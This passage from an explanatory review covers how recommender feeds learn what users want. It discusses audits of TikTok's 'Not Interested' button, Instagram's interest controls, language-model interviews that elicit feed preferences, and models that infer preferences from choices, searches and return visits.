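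Findings like these go out of date, so the figures for YouTube are best read as a record of 2022. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got markedly different results. It also found signs that TikTok may ignore some of simulated users' likes and follows, which would bias an audit.

The most recent audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), examines TikTok's mobile app. The researchers found a way to clone an account by replaying its viewing history to TikTok's servers from new accounts. Because the clones start with the same history, later differences between their feeds should come mainly from what each clone does next, plus some randomness in the feed.

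The researchers first trained an account to receive many cooking videos and then cloned it. Each approach below used two clones, which saw 400 videos between them:

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
| --- | --- |
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button had more effect than the viewing just before it, and these accounts then saw about as much cooking content as accounts that had never shown an interest in it. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten and made no significant difference in the other five.

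The researchers then had some accounts stop objecting and go back to watching the topic. In five of the 15 runs, an account that had used the button soon received significantly more of the topic than its twin that kept pressing it. The same happened in 11 runs for accounts that had only skipped, so the button gave more protection than skipping. The increase isn't necessarily a fault in the feed, because these accounts had started watching the topic again.

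Like the simulated viewers on YouTube, these accounts behaved more single-mindedly than people do. They rejected every video they recognised as on topic and showed no other interests. Kaplan and colleagues note that real users may press the button, get a statistically significant reduction and still see far more of the topic than they expected. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video.

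Instagram's figures on unwanted content are less informative than its figures on requested content. By default, a filter removes candidate videos from the same group as an interest the user has suppressed. In a randomised experiment, Meta also ranked ordinary recommendations lower if they resembled the suppressed interest. Compared with the filter alone, this reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared in the feed by 11.8 per cent on the same day, and by 21.8, 15.3 and 24.0 per cent after 7, 14 and 28 days.

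The improvement lasted a month, which is encouraging, but Guo and colleagues don't report what share of suppressed interests reappeared. If half had reappeared on the first day with the old filter, 44 per cent would still reappear with the new method. If only 5 per cent had reappeared, the new figure would be 4.4 per cent. The new method would serve the reader with the sick friend badly in the first case and well in the second, and only Meta knows which is closer to the truth.

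### The rest of the feed

If the system promoted every painting video when a user asked for more painting, the feed would soon contain little else. To prevent this, CLEAR keeps a running count of how much of each interest a user has recently seen. The count includes matching videos that the ordinary recommender found, and older views gradually count for less. The system stops promoting an interest when its count is high and looks for new videos again when the count falls. Updating the count in real time instead of once a day, and adjusting how strongly the system holds an interest back, led to a 15.4 per cent fall in Meta's measure of days on which one interest flooded the feed. Guo and colleagues don't say how common such days were.

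SteerEval also checked whether steering damages unrelated recommendations. Each list of 100 films included the one the user watched next. The researchers ranked that film, before and after the edit, against the 49 others that matched it in having or lacking the requested topic. Asking for less of a topic moved the film by less than one place on average. Asking for more lowered it by 3.4 places if it had the topic and raised it by one place if it didn't. Zhou and colleagues conclude that steering largely preserves accuracy, but there was little accuracy to lose, since the film started at around 20th of 50 and a random order would put it at about 25th. The live test of Shape Your Feed, in which people disliked fewer posts overall, is better evidence that following instructions needn't spoil a feed.

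On Instagram, people with at least one added interest liked 11.55 per cent of the recommendations that matched one, compared with 9.90 per cent of their other recommendations. They also gave the matching videos a better ratio of positive to negative feedback through the app's controls. Yet they skipped the matching videos within three seconds more often and spent 10 per cent less time on each. This could be because people approve of what they asked for but find it less gripping than what the recommender picks from their behaviour. It could also be because Meta has fewer good videos to choose from when it limits itself to a topic.

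The comparison can't settle this, because it is between different videos shown to the same people, not between randomly assigned groups. It also can't show whether adding an interest improved the whole feed, and Guo and colleagues don't report asking users if it did. Outside researchers could learn more by adapting the cloning method to Instagram and editing the interest profile of one clone but not its twin's. They would then have to ask real people which feed they preferred.

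## Wants that people leave unsaid, and interviews that draw them out

A feed can match a request exactly and still disappoint the person who wrote it. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may find that most of them are cruel, or about football. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Lindsay Popowski and colleagues at Stanford University call the underlying problem the articulation gap. People want custom feeds, but when they describe one they don't foresee the choices it involves, such as how much sarcasm a light-hearted feed should allow. The researchers link this to psychological findings that people think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and that they plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong.

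A person who asks for "funny posts" may leave out several kinds of preference. Some are preferences they already have but don't mention. For example, they may have disliked football jokes for years and would say so at once if asked.

Other wants are hard to put into words. One user of *Bonsai*, the system that builds Bluesky feeds from written descriptions, tried to ask for "my specific humor" and found it "pretty hard to do". Another compared choosing a feed to recognising pornography, which a judge famously couldn't define but knew on sight.

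Still other wants form only when a person sees an example. Someone may have no opinion on whether posts mocking a stranger's wedding photos are funny until they see one, decide it isn't, and want no more of them.

A question is enough to bring out a preference that someone forgot to mention, while examples may work better for one they can't describe. But either can also help create a preference, so it is difficult to tell whether the person had it before the interview.

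Some people also know what they want but would rather not write it down. One Bonsai user wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when other people had to live through it.

### How the interview works

Popowski and colleagues built an interviewer from the language model GPT-5. It starts from the person's own description of a feed and asks one question at a time, ideally two or three in each of three stages:

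1. Purpose: what the feed is for and how the person wants to feel while reading it.
2. Topics: which neighbouring subjects to include and which to leave out.
3. Qualities: what tone, framing or level of detail makes a post good or bad.

For "funny posts", the interviewer might ask whether the person wants to unwind or to find jokes to send to friends, and then whether pet stories count. In a real question from the third stage, the interviewer asked how sharp the snark should be, with options from light and playful to "full-on spicy takes". After each answer, the person marks the preference as essential, preferred or mildly preferred. The model moves on when it has enough information for the stage or when the person keeps saying they don't mind.

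It then writes a specification, which the person can correct, describing which posts should score close to 1, which should get middling scores, and which should be penalised or scored zero. One participant had asked only for unbiased, reliable and well-sourced news. Their specification called for calm, factual updates focused on the United States, with a link to a source, and penalised clickbait questions and appeals to call one's representatives.

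A language model builds the feed by filtering 10,000 stored Bluesky posts for any that might be relevant, then rating those against the specification. When the researchers combined the two steps, posts on excluded topics scored well because they met the other criteria.

### What participants preferred

The study had 400 participants in the United States. Everyone first wrote a baseline description of a feed, with minimal instructions. The researchers then randomly assigned half to the interview. The other half wrote a second description, with advice to consider what the interviewer asks about: purpose, topics, feelings and what to avoid. Each person saw their baseline feed and their new one side by side in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

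| | Interview | Second written description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the baseline | 29% | 28% |

Among people who had a preference, about 62 per cent of those interviewed chose the new feed, compared with 54 per cent of those who wrote again. Only the interview group's preference was statistically significant. Advice alone seems to have helped little, and several people in the writing group couldn't tell their two feeds apart.

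When people rated individual posts, they liked 56 per cent of those in the interview feed and 50 per cent of those in the baseline. They disliked 22 per cent in the interview feed and 28 per cent in the baseline. In a feed of 20 posts, that means roughly one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

However, the interview produced a long, graded specification written by a language model, while the writing group's feed relied on the participants' own words, so some of the gain may come from the format. The researchers could have tested this by having the model expand people's descriptions into the same format without asking them any questions.

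More detail can also make a feed worse. In an earlier study of 102 people, one participant wanted positive posts that would help them learn and grow, but the interview turned towards fashion, and they preferred the baseline feed because it was more positive. Participants liked more of the posts in the interview feed but were almost evenly split on the feeds as a whole, with 40 per cent preferring the interview version and 38 per cent the baseline. The researchers then told the interviewer to avoid excessive detail and added the importance ratings, but some participants in the larger study still found their interview feeds repetitive.

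The interview took longer than writing, but ratings of mental demand and effort were about the same. On scales from 0 to 20, interviewed participants reported slightly less frustration (3.4 against 4.0) and felt more successful (17.1 against 15.1). Some complained that the interviewer was slow to reply. Participants were paid and had set aside about 40 minutes, so the ratings don't show how many people would finish an interview on their phones.

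### Teaching by example and building from intentions

A teachable feed learns from examples that people deliberately give it, so someone who can't describe their sense of humour could show it posts they find funny. In one proposed design, when a user likes a post, the system splits it into its author, text, pictures and topic, and the user marks the parts that mattered. Users can also save posts in collections, and the system suggests similar posts for each collection so that users can check what it has learned.

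People can give examples instead of putting what they want into words, but examples can be as ambiguous as likes. Someone who marks the text as the important part of a post still hasn't explained what was funny about it. People can also save only posts they have already come across.

Bonsai works in the opposite direction, from intentions to posts. A language model turns a short description into suggested sources and written rules, which the user edits. Fifteen people tried it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds, often very specific ones, such as posts about making video games but not about playing them. One liked being able to reply to or share posts without worrying that this would change the feed. But six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. Several wanted to add examples of posts they liked or disliked, and one suggested telling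 the feed in conversation what they had seen too much of. All but one of the participants were academics, who may be unusually comfortable writing specifications.

*Bonsai* also describes an experiment by Leijie Wang and others that compared three ways for people to make personal filters: labelling examples, writing rules and instructing a language model. Instructing the model quickly produced filters that performed well. A sensible way to combine methods would be to start with a description and correct it with examples.

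### Choosing which question to ask

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could choose its own questions. GPT-4 questioned each person for five minutes, using either invented examples to judge, yes-or-no questions or open-ended questions. It then predicted the person's answers to new cases. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

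The experiment involved 388 people and three tasks: recommending articles, judging when stealing bread is acceptable, and deciding which email addresses are valid. The questions led to better predictions than people's own written instructions in six of ten comparisons, though not all the gains were statistically significant. For recommending articles, the questions also worked better than having people label real news stories. One person in the email task showed the articulation gap by writing that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepting one ending in ".edu".

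Later systems try to choose questions more systematically. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model on the questions that led to good answers for simulated users. After two rounds of training, its answers were preferable to the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, instead calculate how much each question would reveal:

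gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer

Suppose half of all users like gentle humour and half like sharp humour. The uncertainty about which group a user belongs to is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If 90 per cent of the sharp group and 10 per cent of the gentle group enjoy jokes about strangers, the answer to a question about such jokes predicts the user's group with 90 per cent accuracy. This cuts the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other like puns, a question about puns gains only 0.03 bits, so the system should ask the question about strangers first.

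Bose and colleagues tested this method on simulated users' preferences for how an AI assistant explains its answers. Each user cared about only two to four qualities. The answers matched users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. The method also uses patterns among other users to infer preferences that its questions didn't cover. This saves time, but the inferences will be wrong for someone with an unusual combination of tastes, such as a person who likes gentle humour and also enjoys jokes about strangers.

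*VISTA* (2026) adds a rule that the system stops asking questions once the best remaining one would reveal much less than the best one did at the start. Such a rule could help Popowski and colleagues' interviewer, which sometimes went on to ask about details people didn't care about. Early in a conversation, people in *When and How to Ask* (2026) mostly preferred questions about general attributes to questions about particular items. For "funny posts", that would mean asking about dry or silly humour before showing any jokes.

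### Does the interviewer plant the preferences it finds?

An interviewer that asks "Would you like satire or wordplay?" may lead someone to believe they have always wanted satire. Popowski and colleagues provide some support for this worry. Their participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and the researchers accept that the suggestions "actively shape preference formation". Interviewed participants also gave every feed lower ratings, perhaps because they had become clearer about what they wanted, or perhaps because they were judging posts by standards they had just picked up from the interviewer.

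People's approval of the result can't settle the matter, because being asked questions can make them less critical. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people an AI assistant's answers to everyday problems, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. That half were more satisfied, spent less time checking the answers and accepted 52 per cent of those containing a planted mistake, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. Part of this difference could reflect a better fit with their preferences. But they also accepted faulty answers more often when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about (60 per cent) than when it was elsewhere (43 per cent). Someone who has just discussed humour with an interviewer might likewise be too ready to believe that the feed matches their taste in humour.

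Li and colleagues checked whether talking to the model planted preferences in people, and found no sign that it did. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had talked to the model or written their own instructions. This suggests that the model didn't push people in one direction, but the comparison could miss changes in individuals. If the model's questions led five people to like satire and five others to dislike it, the share saying yes would stay the same.

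Tests with simulated users can't help here. In *STaR-GATE* and in Bose and colleagues' work, each simulated user's preferences are fixed from the start, so questions can only reveal them. The same is true of *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), which measures how well a model's questions recover a user profile.

A better test would have people rate posts before and after the interview. If the interview uncovers existing preferences, its specification should predict the earlier ratings better than the person's own description does. If it creates them, the improvement should appear only in the later ratings. Researchers could also vary the suggestions at random, offering satire and wordplay to some of the people who ask for "funny posts", and slapstick and animal stories to others. If people's answers followed the suggestions, that would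 be evidence that the interview creates preferences, especially if the answers changed when another interviewer offered different options a month later.

Neither result would make a preference formed during an interview worthless. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them, and someone new to a subject may need that help. Whether such a preference existed beforehand matters less than whether the person saw a fair range of options and still holds it after using the feed for a while. Popowski and colleagues' study took place in a single session, so it can't show whether people who asked for satire still wanted it the following week.

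## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences

An interview covers a few subjects, and most people will never take part in one. Carroll and colleagues note that users put only a small part of what they want into words, so a recommender has to infer the rest from what they do. Methods that estimate what a person wants from choices, ratings, words or other behaviour are called preference learning. When behaviour is the only evidence, these methods have to assume how wants lead to actions, and most of the difficulty is in getting that assumption right.

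### Working back from choices

The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, though not every time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, express it with the Boltzmann formula, which psychologists and economists also use:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / [exp(β · r(c₁)) + exp(β · r(c₂)) + …]

Here r(c) is how much option c is worth to the person, and the sum covers every option they could have chosen. The constant β measures how reliably they pick the option worth more to them. Suppose a gardening video is worth 2 to someone and a video about an illness is worth 1. With β at 0, they choose at random. With β at 1, they choose the gardening video 73 per cent of the time, and with β at 5, more than 99 per cent.

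A system that has only the choices estimates r by finding values that would make those choices likely. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a given numerical score, called a reward, whereas the inverse version estimates the reward from the actions.

Choices alone can't determine the scale of a person's preferences. Someone who picks gardening 73 per cent of the time might value it 1 unit more than the alternative with β at 1, or 2 units more with β at 0.5. This ambiguity does little harm, since gardening ranks higher either way. Being wrong about the available options does more harm. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system often has to guess what these were, and may guess wrong. Someone who watches an illness video in a feed full of illness videos has chosen it over closing the app. If the system assumes gardening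 videos were also available, it will infer a preference for illness videos over gardening that the person may not have.

### Ten videos and one search

Take the reader with the sick friend again, and suppose there are only two explanations for the viewing: a lasting interest in the disease, or worry that will pass. Before seeing any behaviour, the system gives lasting interest a probability of 0.2. An interested person finishes an explainer video with probability 0.8 and a worried one with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives this result after one finished video:

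0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.16 / 0.72 ≈ 0.22

The estimate barely changes, because both kinds of people usually finish. But each further finished video multiplies the odds of lasting interest by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The estimate reaches 0.49 after ten finished videos and 0.93 after thirty, which a worried person could easily watch in two weeks.

This calculation treats the views as independent evidence, which they aren't. A worried reader who has just finished one video at midnight is more likely to finish the next, and the feed responds to the first view by showing more videos like it. In the extreme case, anyone who finishes the first video finishes all ten. Ten views then provide no more information than one, so the estimate should stay at 0.22.

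A search seems more telling because the person has to think of it and type it. If interested people are six times as likely as worried ones to search for the name of the disease, a single search raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, further than ten videos did even on the mistaken calculation. But worry also sends people to the search box, perhaps more often than interest does. The result depends heavily on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an interested person is to search:

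| Likelihood ratio of a search | Probability of lasting interest afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |

If worried people search for a topic twice as often as interested people, a search for it is evidence against a lasting interest. The search log doesn't show which searchers were worried, so the ratio can't be estimated from the log alone. The most direct way to estimate it would be to ask some of the searchers whether they were worried.

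### Why more data may not help

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) call a task an inversion problem if its goal involves a mental state that behavioural data don't measure. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to come back, but converting those times into distances requires the physics of sound in water, which more recordings can't replace. Similarly, more viewing data can improve a prediction of what someone will watch next without revealing why they watch it. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms which learn from behaviour infer preferences incorrectly when psychological biases affect people's decisions.

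A recommender can therefore predict behaviour accurately even when its inference is wrong. The essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* notes that margarine consumption might predict the divorce rate well without causing any divorces. It proposes the harder test of whether an inferred quantity supports good predictions in a wide variety of situations, including ones unlike the training data. An inferred "interest in the disease" would fail this test for Trattner's reader, because it would stop predicting their viewing once the good news arrived.

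In principle, even this test is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward, meaning what they want, and a planner, meaning everything that turns wants into actions, including habits and mistakes. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and simply produce the observed behaviour. Here are five explanations of the dieter who watches cake videos late at night:

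| What the dieter wants | How the dieter chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Whatever they watch | Always picks what they want most |
| The opposite of whatever they watch | Always picks what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Follows fixed habits |
| Fewer cake videos | Chooses well by day and gives in to temptation at night |
| Cake videos as a harmless substitute for cake | Chooses well at all hours |

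All five can predict exactly the same viewing. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit, favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. The first three explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, while the fourth also has to describe when temptation strikes and how strongly. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, but a plausible one given how irregular human biases are.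 In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody would believe in a dieter who always picks what they want least. People constantly judge one another's motives and often reach the same verdict, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that designers have to build some in. A mild one is enough to rule out the perverse dieter. It is much harder to find one that can tell whether a dieter is giving in to temptation or enjoying a harmless substitute, since ordinary people do both. A recommender would need to treat the two cases differently.

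Asking the dieter would help, but an answer is also behaviour, and it counts as evidence only if people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is easier to defend than any general rule about what a click at midnight means.

### When longer sessions leave people worse off

A platform that picks the wrong explanation for users' behaviour can harm the people it is trying to please. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a model in which each user consists of two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. If the current item appeals to the impulsive one, it goes straight on to the next. The reflective one decides whether to open the app, and decides whether to stay only when the impulsive one isn't interested. The model counts only the reflective one's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

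A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is still getting something out of the feed. In the second it has had enough, but the impulsive side keeps scrolling. The expected length and welfare are:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item, and W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing in that time. After each item, q is the chance that the reflective side still wants more, and p is the chance that the impulsive side carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the quality that makes people reach for another potato chip. With v at 1.5, W at 1 and q at 0.9, the formulas give:

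| Moreishness p | Items the user wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.85, a visit would bring more than five extra items and leave the user worse off than staying away. The user's reflective side foresees this, so the user stops opening the app. In the platform's data, engagement rises steadily and then the user quits without warning.

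A platform that measures only session length would count the rise from 10 items to 14 as a success. It would be right if p had stayed at 0 and better videos had raised the number of items the user wanted from 10 to 14, since welfare would then have risen from 5 to 7. But the session is 14 items long in both cases, so the platform can't tell from its length which has happened.

The platform in this model cares only about the user's welfare, so the harm comes from misreading behaviour, not from a profit motive. A browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed for the user would have the same problem if it could use only the user's activity. When only moreishness, p, varies, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero welfare, because the platform keeps raising p until the user is about to leave. If more gripping videos are also more worthwhile, however, session length and welfare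 rise together at first and diverge later.

This shows what can happen but does not estimate p for any real feed. It also assumes that people accurately foresee how a session will go. It treats every impulsive item after the reflective side has finished as worthless, a judgement the dieter might reject.

### Separate models for separate signals

People put more thought into some choices than others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that in the Facebook research by Agan and others, the main feed was biased towards a user's own racial or religious group, but the suggestions of new friends, where the data showed people choosing more deliberately, were not. If people's quick and slow choices suggest different preferences about some kind of content, a recommender should rely less on the quick choices for that content.

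Jeon and colleagues offer a general way to combine such signals. For each signal, the designer specifies the options the person had and translates each option into an outcome the person could care about. In robotics, for which they developed the method, someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so the robot should infer that they preferred it to stop where it was rather than do what it was about to do. In a feed, pressing "Not interested" would count as choosing a feed with fewer such videos over the current one, and finishing a video would count as choosing it over the next. Each signal is then used to update the same estimate of the person's preferences by Bayes' rule.

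A designer could also give each signal its own β. Suppose the system is trying to determine whether gardening videos are worth 1 more to someone than illness videos, or 1 less. Each time the person chooses gardening, the odds of the first possibility are multiplied by exp(β). If β is 2 for a choice on a settings page, the factor is 7.4. If β is 0.2 for late-night viewing, the factor is 1.22. One choice in settings therefore counts as much as ten late-night views.

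With this approach, eleven late-night views of illness videos would outweigh the user's choice in settings. A low β describes random mistakes that eventually cancel out, but temptation and worry push the user in the same direction night after night. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of this kind throw off any method that treats errors as noise. The separate models therefore have to describe how each signal misleads, which someone must already know.

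People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this habit by tracking eye movements, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use this case to argue that even a partial correction is worth having. They also suggest surveying a small sample of people to learn how behaviour relates to their answers. They imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owners eat, including too many Doritos. A survey might show that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful a week and that 18-year-old athletes hardly mind, and the pantry could apply these findings to everyone in each group.

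This works only if people who look alike in the data also have similar regrets, and it would fail a 50-year-old who simply loves Doritos. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, treat this as a central dilemma for behavioural economics. Leaving choices alone does little about people's mistakes, but nudging everyone in one direction ignores that they want different things. They propose using AI as a "thought partner" that helps each person approach reflective equilibrium, where their particular judgments and general principles fit together. The person would then help decide which late-night views were mistakes, but the system would no longer be learning from behaviour alone.

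### Anchoring on one trusted signal

A platform may be able to interpret all its signals if it trusts one of them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on notifications that Twitter's algorithms sent users. They defined value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about whether a person values a notification, and aimed to estimate its probability from everything the person did. Their trusted signal, or anchor, was the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on something they value.

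Suppose that 10 per cent of people who open a notification they don't value then press the button. If 3 per cent of all openers press it, about 30 per cent of openers didn't value what they opened. If only 1 per cent of openers who also replied to the tweet press it, about 10 per cent of these repliers didn't value what they opened, so a reply is evidence of value. The method extends this reasoning to many signals at once.

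The calculation needs the figure of 10 per cent, which the platform can't observe. Milli and colleagues worked out the equivalent rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assuming that people valued none of the first kind and half of the second. They describe this as a heuristic for rough estimates. The method also has to allow for links between signals. They fitted three versions to three days of data from millions of users, each starting from a probability of 0.5:

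| What the person did | All signals independent | Link from opening to the button left out | Full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked on the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Here, treating the signals as independent produced negative probabilities, which the researchers set to zero. The same mistake had inflated the ten video views. The second version put most signals below 0.5, which would mean that watching a video showed that someone didn't want it. The researchers traced this to people who opened a notification to find out what it was before rejecting it. Once they added the link between opening and rejecting a notification, every sign of interest raised the estimate.

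The full model can also draw distinctions that a weighted sum of separate signals can't. For example, a long time in the app is strong evidence of value if the person opened the notification from their phone's home screen (0.91), but weaker evidence if they were already in the app when they clicked (0.64), since they might have stayed anyway.

But the main evidence for the full model is that its results look reasonable, and the researchers revised the model when the results didn't. They acknowledge that a proper validation would need other evidence, such as a comparison of its estimates with survey answers. The figure for replies gives some reason for doubt, because replies on X barely matched people's stated values in the study by Epstein and colleagues. The method assumes that, among people who open a tweet but don't value it, those who reply are as likely to press the button as those who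 don't reply. But someone who enjoys a fight, or has already vented in the reply, may not press it. The model would then count angry replies as evidence of value. The two studies used different measures and covered different parts of the platform, so the discrepancy doesn't prove the model wrong.

The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. Milli and colleagues rejected the Favourite button because people use it to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation. "See less often" is a clearer signal, but it records a judgment at one moment. The reader with the sick friend would rightly not have pressed it during the two weeks of worry.

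### Using return visits

Behaviour over the following days may reveal what a single session can't. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a platform discovers the harm only when the user quits. They assume instead that every session changes how soon and how often a person comes back, so that warning signs appear earlier. An impulsive session leaves an urge to return that fades quickly, while a worthwhile one has a weaker but longer-lasting effect:

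return rate = base rate + sum over past sessions of [a · d₁ · exp(−d₁ · t) + b · d₂ · exp(−d₂ · t)]

Here t is the time since a past session, a is that session's impulsive pull and b is its lasting value. The rates at which the two effects fade are d₁ and d₂, and d₁ is the larger. Agarwal and colleagues mostly used 4 and 1 in their simulations. Compare a clickbait session, with a at 0.4 and b at 0.1, with a useful one that has these figures reversed, and measure time in days:

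| Time since the session | Added return rate, clickbait | Added return rate, useful session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session directly triggers half an extra visit on average, so the sessions differ only in the timing of those visits, which a simple count would miss. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a system can recover a person's impulsive and lasting tastes from the timing of visits and the items in each session. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different rates and that the items shown don't depend on when the person visited before. The second condition is a strong one for feeds that are constantly updated in response to users' behaviour.

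The researchers tested the method on artificial data generated by their own model. Ranking items by estimated lasting value achieved the highest value the simulation allowed. Ranking by impulse and value combined achieved little more than half of that once the two conflicted even slightly. When the effects of impulse and value faded at the same rate, the method could no longer tell them apart. The test of fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which again assumes that those people want similar things.

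The method finds a fast effect and a slow one, and the designer labels the slow one "value". Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that satisfaction and long-term use go together, but they leave long-term addiction out of the model. A compulsive habit that brings someone back every day for years would look like lasting value. The method could also miss real value. A video that shows someone how to fix a dripping tap may be the most useful thing they watch all month, yet give them no reason to come back.

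## Language models that infer interests from searches and browsing

To interpret a search for symptoms using Bayes' rule, someone has to specify how often worried people make such searches. A language model has learned from ordinary writing that people look up symptoms when they are frightened, so it can suggest explanations that no designer listed. It can also interpret a search, a news page and a video title together. It still relies on assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, but these are hidden in the model and harder to check.

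### From a history to statements about a person

Most such systems select events, propose statements about the person, attach evidence and confidence to each, and revise them as new events arrive. Suppose the reader with the sick friend lets a language model examine two weeks of activity:

- searches about growing tomatoes on a balcony, on six different days, and an order for pots
- four gardening videos closed within 20 seconds, each followed by a written guide read to the end
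- a search for the early symptoms of a disease, and eleven pages about it

Selecting events takes some care because repetition can mislead. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that browser tabs often represent unfinished tasks as well as current interests. It suggests combining several signals, such as reworded searches, abandoned pages and whether the person followed through with a booking or payment. Here, the order for pots is strong evidence of this kind. The model might write:

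| Statement | Evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows tomatoes on a balcony | Searches on six days, order for pots | 0.9 |
| Fears having the disease | Search for symptoms, eleven pages | 0.6 |
| Prefers written instructions to video | Four abandoned videos, four finished guides | 0.5 |

The statement about tomatoes is well supported. The one about fear is a plausible error, because the friend may be the one who is ill. The one about written instructions describes a preference the reader has never stated but might confirm at once if asked. It could also be wrong, since someone browsing in a quiet office would have the same browsing history.

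The next day, the reader opens a page about what to say to a friend who is waiting for test results. The model should lower its confidence in the fear to perhaps 0.2 and add a statement about a friend. A system that only counted clicks by topic would treat this page as a twelfth sign of interest in the disease.

*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant whose language model is instructed to cite records that support each insight and not to treat a recurring app, website or task as a preference.

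Researchers judge such statements by whether they predict what the person does next, match the recorded evidence, or are accepted by the person. Until the page about the friend appeared, "fears having the disease" would have passed the first two tests. It predicted more reading about the disease and a dozen events supported it, so only the person could have said it was false.

### General User Models

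*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to everything a person does on a computer. The system takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and an AI model turns them into text. A language model then writes its reasoning, a statement about the person and a confidence score from 1 to 10. If the new statement resembles or contradicts older ones, the model revises them. In one example, the system had recorded that the user periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, and then that the user had sent some to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6. The model merged these statements into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10, which is a large increase given that both observations may have come from the same week.

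The model also estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date. When the system looks for statements relevant to a task, it multiplies the relevance of each by:

exp(−2 · α · age)

Here age is in days, and a higher α makes the statement lose relevance faster. If "reading about the disease" had an α of 0.5, a week would cut its relevance to about a thousandth. If "grows tomatoes" had an α of 0.01, it would keep 87 per cent of its relevance over the same period. This would suit the reader well, but the model has to guess that the interest in the disease will be brief, and the reading history leaves that uncertain.

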